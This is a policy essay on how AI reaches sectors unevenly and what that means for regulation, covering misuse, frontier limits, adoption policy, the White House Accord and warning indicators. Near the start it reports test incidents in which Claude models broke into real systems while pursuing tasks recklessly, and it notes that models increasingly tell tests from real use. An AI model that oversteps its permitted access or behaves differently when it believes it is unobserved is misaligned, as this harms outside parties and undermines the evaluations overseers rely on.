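Cyberattacks and other deliberate misuse need only a few capable systems. A criminal group with a good AI agent could attack a hospital that has never bought any AI. Loss of control could start with even fewer users, inside the company that built the system. *When AI builds itself* says that Anthropic is handing a growing share of AI development to AI, and that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Taken far enough, this could lead to a system that designs its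 own successor, which might make it harder for people to stay in control. The paper adds that this has not happened and may never happen. If it does, most of the world's offices could still be working as they did in 2020.

Several incidents in 2026 showed that AI can affect outsiders while its developer is only testing it. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according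 to CNN and The Indian Express.

In these incidents, the models could enter a company's systems whether or not it was a customer. Human error played a large part, and the incidents are weak evidence about how much damage a more capable model could do. But no one could have foreseen them from adoption or productivity figures.

The two classes of risk overlap somewhat. Wide adoption gives more people access to capable models, including people who want to misuse them. It also connects more AI agents to companies' payments and records, and an attacker might hijack those agents.

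How much people worry about losing control of AI depends heavily on how researchers ask. When Quinnipiac asked Americans directly about the threat to human survival, 73% were concerned. In Anthropic's open-ended interviews, only 6.7% of Claude users raised existential risk or uncontrollable AI. The samples differ, but the question format also matters, because it is easier to agree that something is worrying than to think of it unprompted. Given a list of 20 harms, Americans in the Public Record survey chose criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue". However, in Robert Wiblin's interview with Eileen Yam, who directs research on science and society at Pew, the fear that AI is fundamentally uncontrollable is among the main reasons given for public unease.

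### Slow growth is not proof of safety

AI could be dangerous even though it has had little effect on measured productivity so far, because much of what slows it down in business doesn't slow down an attacker. An insurer that uses an AI agent to settle claims has to satisfy its regulator and check the agent's work, while a criminal can skip both and ignore failed attempts. An agent that succeeded only 5% of the time would be useless to the insurer, but a criminal who used it to make 50 independent attempts to break into a system would have a 92% chance of at least one success.

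Attackers also face obstacles. Defenders can use AI too, AI companies try to block dangerous requests, and misuse that involves physical work has bottlenecks. For example, the mid-2025 models in the trial by Hong and colleagues gave novices no significant help with laboratory work. The argument that slow diffusion gives some protection is therefore reasonable for biological weapons, at least with the models of that time, but much weaker for attacks carried out entirely on computers.

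### Frontier results are not proof of change everywhere

People can also, just as easily, see rapid progress in one field and overestimate how soon AI will change others. An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis is strong evidence that AI can do extraordinary mathematics, and it should make people take the dangers of highly capable systems more seriously, but it is poor evidence that hospitals will need fewer nurses in 2028. Someone at Anthropic who has seen agents take over much of a programmer's day could easily make this mistake by assuming that other jobs are similar. The 75% in the expectations survey is the share of their own work that staff think AI could do, not a forecast of how much a school or a building firm would actually hand over.

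Even businesses have found it hard to predict how quickly they would adopt AI. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, reports that adoption was at first slower than businesses expected, then briefly faster, before their forecasts became fairly accurate. A manager who responded to the first error by discounting every prediction about AI would have been unprepared when adoption then exceeded the forecasts.

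## What uneven arrival means for governance

Businesses had trouble predicting their own use of AI, and a government has to make rules for all of them at once. A law passed in 2026 may come after programmers have reorganised their work but years before nurses have.

### When to act

David Collingridge, a British researcher on technology policy, described the basic problem, now called Collingridge's dilemma, in "The Social Control of Technology" (1980). While a technology is new, a government can change its course easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

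Leaded petrol is a good example. American companies began selling it in 1923. After several refinery workers died of lead poisoning, a government committee studied the fuel and in 1926 found no good grounds for banning it. By the 1970s researchers had much better evidence that lead harmed children, but refineries and engines had come to depend on it. The United States did not ban it for cars until 1996, and drivers in Algeria could buy it until 2021.

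The imaginary insurer would face a similar problem if a law required a person to read every claim in full. If the law came before the insurer reorganised, it would cost nothing, because the 200 handlers already do this. Afterwards, the insurer would have only 138 handlers, who check AI summaries instead. It would have to find and train 62 more people, and would probably lobby hard to avoid that.

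The European Union's AI Act shows the risk of regulating early. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out. The draft sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, which doesn't work well for a chatbot that can both write poems and screen job applicants. Legislators had to add separate rules for general-purpose models before they passed the Act in 2024.

Bengio and colleagues call AI's version of the problem the "evidence dilemma". Acting early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. Waiting may not even produce the data, because models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, and testers can therefore miss a dangerous ability however long they take.

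Because AI arrives unevenly, a single law can be too late for software companies and too early for hospitals. But slow sectors can learn from fast ones. A health ministry worried about how junior doctors will learn to make decisions can look at what law firms did when AI began drafting their documents. These lessons don't help with harms specific to medicine, or with a cyberattack that hits every sector in the same week.

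Sarma and colleagues suggest timing each policy by the evidence that matters most for it. Safety and security measures should respond to what AI can do, while help for workers can respond to visible effects such as job losses. They also want governments to decide in advance which developments would make them revise their plans, such as AI doing more than half of AI research.

Waiting for damage before acting is a bad plan for security, and it is also risky for jobs. If a retraining scheme takes two years to set up and the course lasts a year, people who lose their jobs when the government first notices a problem will wait two years for the course to start and three to finish it. A government could design the scheme now and start it only if hiring falls. Collingridge favoured decisions that are easy to correct. A mistake in a rule that expires after three years unless parliament renews it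 does less harm than a mistake in a permanent one.

### Whether to regulate models or their uses

In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor argue for resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm whatever course AI takes. They want governments to require incident reports, protect whistleblowers, help defenders use AI and keep the market competitive, partly through open models. They would put most defences against misuse outside the model. A model lacks the context to determine whether a persuasive email will be used to sell shoes or steal passwords, but an email filter or a bank may be able to stop the theft.

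Some researchers oppose restricting powerful models to a few trusted companies because such restrictions get harder to enforce as training gets cheaper and would leave everyone dependent on the same few models. One flaw could then affect thousands of organisations. Sector regulators also know things that a general test of a model can't reveal. For example, the Food and Drug Administration could ask how well IDx-DR detected one eye disease in real clinics.

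The leading labs have moved towards limits on the models themselves. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, can surpass them. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, labs would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

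Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had already suggested a way to set the limits, which each lab would promise not to cross until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. The limits would depend partly on how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Researchers often express this as perplexity, and a lower figure is better. A model with a perplexity of ten is on average as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options.

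Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the idea but argued that perplexity doesn't capture much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Labs teach models to solve problems and write code in a second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which perplexity doesn't measure. A limit on perplexity alone would therefore push labs to do more of their training in that stage.

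Thresholds based on computing power have a similar weakness. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A lab that found a more efficient way to train could build an equally capable model with fewer operations and stay below the threshold.

Dario Amodei wants legislation as well as promises. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists his proposed principles, which include compulsory risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, and a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own development. Large labs can comply with such rules more easily than new competitors can. That is a reason to examine the details but not to reject the rules, since a speed limit would also heavily burden Anthropic.

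Uneven arrival strengthens the case for limits on frontier AI, because defences also spread unevenly. The money, skills and modern software that let a bank adopt AI early also let it protect itself early, while a rural hospital may have none of these. Resilience requires thousands of organisations to protect themselves, and an attacker can look for the ones that haven't. A limit on frontier AI needs the cooperation of only a few companies, though every capable company outside the agreement weakens it.

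Limits on frontier models would not prevent most harm from ordinary systems. Epic's sepsis tool, which was far from the frontier, failed in hospitals, and an insurer can wrongly refuse claims using a two-year-old model. Governments therefore have good reason to regulate both models and uses, as the EU's AI Act does with rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, and further rules for the most capable models.

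The harder conflict is over open-weight models. A ban on releasing the most capable ones would keep them from some criminals, but also from a hospital in Senegal that wants to run a model on its own computers. How useful a ban would be depends on whether labs can make their closed models safe. Britain's AI Security Institute thinks current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). That supports restricting releases, but it also means nobody yet knows which safeguards would justify lifting the restrictions.

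### Whether to speed up adoption

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that countries gain power from a general-purpose technology mainly by spreading it through the whole economy. In "Technology and the Rise of Great Powers" (2024) he points out that Germany dominated the new chemical industry before the First World War, but the United States spread machine tools through far more industries and became the leading economy. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many people expected it to overtake America, but American firms went on to make wider use of computers. Ding gives more credit to the schools and universities that trained large numbers of ordinary engineers than to a few brilliant inventors.

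Brookings (2026) concludes that countries without a leading AI lab could still gain from AI by training more people to use it commercially. But Ding's theory rests on only a few cases, and wide adoption is clearly not enough by itself. By 1930 Japan's factories had switched to electric power more completely than America's, yet Japan was still much poorer. His argument would also weaken if AI began to speed up its own development, because a small lead at the frontier might then grow too fast for wider adoption elsewhere to offset.

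Governments that want faster adoption usually start with training, but the evidence for it is weaker than its popularity suggests. In Bick and colleagues' survey, training made no measurable difference to AI use once the researchers accounted for whether employers encouraged AI use and provided tools. Many governments also support short courses with certificates, but Brookings cites an OECD warning that there is little evidence of their value in the labour market. The training Ding describes is years of engineering education, which a two-day course on chatbots doesn't replace.

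Many small American firms say that AI is "not applicable" to their business. A plasterer who says so may be right, while a wholesaler may not have found a use for it yet. Cheaper software helps neither of them, but advisers might help the wholesaler by visiting and setting something up, as Detroit Edison once did with electric motors. In Singapore, where the government runs programmes for small firms, the share using AI rose from 4.2% in 2023 to 14.5% in 2024. Brookings attributes the rise largely to easily available generative AI tools, so it is hard to say how much the programmes added.

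Some regulation could speed up adoption. Suppose 500 small insurers each spend €20,000 checking the same claims software. If they all trusted one shared audit costing €200,000, they would save €9.8 million in total. International standards for managing AI, such as ISO/IEC 42001, are meant to work roughly like this. Brookings acknowledges that support for this idea is still mostly conceptual.

Public services could speed up adoption further, because one decision can affect millions of people. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) urged Britain's incoming government to use AI and digital identities in public services and to build on the work of Greater Manchester's AI and Data Innovation Office. A public service that answers letters in a day instead of a month also helps people who would never buy an AI subscription.

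Australia's "Robodebt" scheme shows the harm a government can do by automating decisions too hastily. It used simple arithmetic rather than modern AI to find people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. The system spread a person's annual income evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, appeared to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. The government sent out debt notices based on these averages and left recipients to prove the notices wrong. In 2020 it promised to refund about 470,000 debts.

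The government had removed the staff who used to check such cases, and the people who received its notices were often the least able to contest them. A country that uses AI in its benefits office before its courts and advice centres can handle the mistakes risks the same result. Using AI to draft replies that an official reads is much safer, because the official can easily correct a bad draft. Governments could reasonably adopt AI quickly where an official reviews its output and slowly where no one does, even if this lowers their adoption figures.

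### Who decides

Countries that use little AI and have no frontier lab can still lose business to AI or suffer attacks that AI makes easier. Two initiatives from late 2026 show how much say these countries have in AI governance.

Donald Trump and the heads of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all this.

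The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on 30 November. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain hopes to agree it with other governments in 2027, when it chairs the G20, a group of large economies.

| | White House Accord | Manchester Compact |
|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Signed | Proposed |
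| Who takes part | The US president, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | G20 governments, if they agree |
| Main aims | Internal controls, internal and external checks, board oversight | Human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks, beneficial use |
| Legal force | None | None so far |

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that it creates no new legal requirements but leaves room for later laws, and that Amodei called it only "a start". In December the companies agreed to form their safety teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to have a board committee meet by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan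 (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The accord sets no penalty for missing a deadline, though a company that missed one might lose favour with the president.

There is a good argument for starting with so few participants. The six signatories include most of the leading American labs, and a president can meet with their chief executives together. A treaty among nearly 200 countries could take a decade, and AI might change several times in that period. If outside audits prevent a dangerous model from escaping a test, people in Kenya benefit even though nobody consulted their government.

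That argument covers risks the participants share, but it works much less well for trade. More than a million people in the Philippines work in call centres and other services for foreign companies. An auditor who checks whether a model breaks into computers has no reason to object when the same model answers customers' calls cheaply and well. Neither initiative includes help for workers whose export jobs disappear, and the American firms that save money have little reason to propose any.

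The G20 is broader than the group at the White House, but it still leaves out most countries. The African Union has a seat, which gives Malawi an indirect voice. The Philippines isn't a member. Like Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, it nominated someone to the expert panel that advised Bengio and colleagues, but the panel gave only technical feedback on a report that makes no policy recommendations. So far, countries outside the main centers of AI development have found it easier to contribute to the evidence than to take part in the decisions.

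Even a rich country with a strong AI industry can depend on decisions made in Washington. Manthorpe writes in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that the Trump administration's decision to cut off access to Anthropic's model Fable caused "a major panic" among AI thinkers outside the United States. A government can't plan a hospital system around a model that another government may withdraw. The EU can at least threaten to restrict sales in its market of about 450 million people. If Malawi restricted sales, AI companies would hardly notice, and Malawian users would lose the most.

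Britain has offered other countries the expertise of its AI Security Institute, which could be more useful to a small country than a seat at a summit. A government with no evaluators of its own could learn whether a model is safe enough for its tax office to use. It would still depend on Britain being willing to help and on the labs letting the institute test their models thoroughly.

### Which indicators would give warning

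Countries and sectors that AI has barely reached need warning before that changes. No single indicator would be enough, because job losses, attacks and rapid progress inside a lab show up in different data.

| Indicator | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work hours in which people use AI | Firms reorganising around AI | Agents that work alone |
| Entry-level hiring in exposed jobs | Fewer openings before any layoffs | Whether AI is the cause |
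| Foreign orders for services | Export work lost to AI abroad | Changes in local firms |
| Incident reports | Attacks and serious failures | Whatever nobody detects or reports |
| Measures from inside AI labs | Rapid progress at the frontier | When ordinary firms will change |

The average share of work hours in which firms use AI can look low while part of an economy is changing fast. If 95 of 100 equal-sized firms use AI in 2% of their work hours and the other five use it in 60%, the average is 4.9%. If five more firms reorganise and reach 60%, the average rises to only 7.8%, though the number of transformed firms has doubled. In addition to the average, statistical offices should publish how many firms exceed a high threshold, such as 25% of work hours. Counting the hours in which employees use AI also leaves out work that agents do on their own, such as settling claims overnight.

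Entry-level hiring gives an earlier signal than unemployment, but mostly in large places. Suppose a region normally has 400 such hires a quarter. If each hire is independent, chance alone will often move the figure by up to 40, or 10%, so officials there can't distinguish a real 10% fall from chance. Over a full year the region has 1,600 hires, and chance usually moves that total by no more than about 5%, which makes a 10% fall easier to detect. In a country with 40,000 hires a quarter, officials could detect the same fall within one quarter. Real hiring varies more than this because one large employer can stop recruiting, so a small region may need even longer. Officials there could get an earlier hint from hiring in the same occupations in places where firms adopted AI first.

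A region that relies on call centres could lose that work to AI while hardly using AI itself. Its government should track contract renewals and how much the call centres' foreign clients use AI. Falling orders might also reflect a recession abroad or a cheaper competitor, so it would help to ask departing clients why they left.

Incident reports are the most useful indicator of misuse, but a region may have no reports only because nobody collects them. Britain's planned Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services such as health, energy and water to report serious attacks within 24 hours. In November 2026 somebody attacked the department that pays British pensions and benefits, and the government suspected that AI tools had helped. At the time, ministers had only promised to review whether the new rules should cover government services. When such a law takes effect,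 reports will probably jump even if attacks don't, so officials shouldn't assume from the jump alone that attacks have increased.

At the frontier, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These figures could give the earliest warning of all, and Sarma and colleagues argue that annual assessments would be too slow if progress is rapid. But outsiders have to be able to check the figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative when examining how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic understandably wanted to avoid helping competitors.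 METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust.

Poor countries may struggle to collect even the simpler figures. Malawi is unlikely to survey businesses every two weeks, as the US Census Bureau does. AI companies could cheaply give each government monthly counts of use by region and type of work from the logs they already keep. The counts would have to include Chinese suppliers, because American companies' counts alone could miss much of the AI use in countries where DeepSeek is popular.
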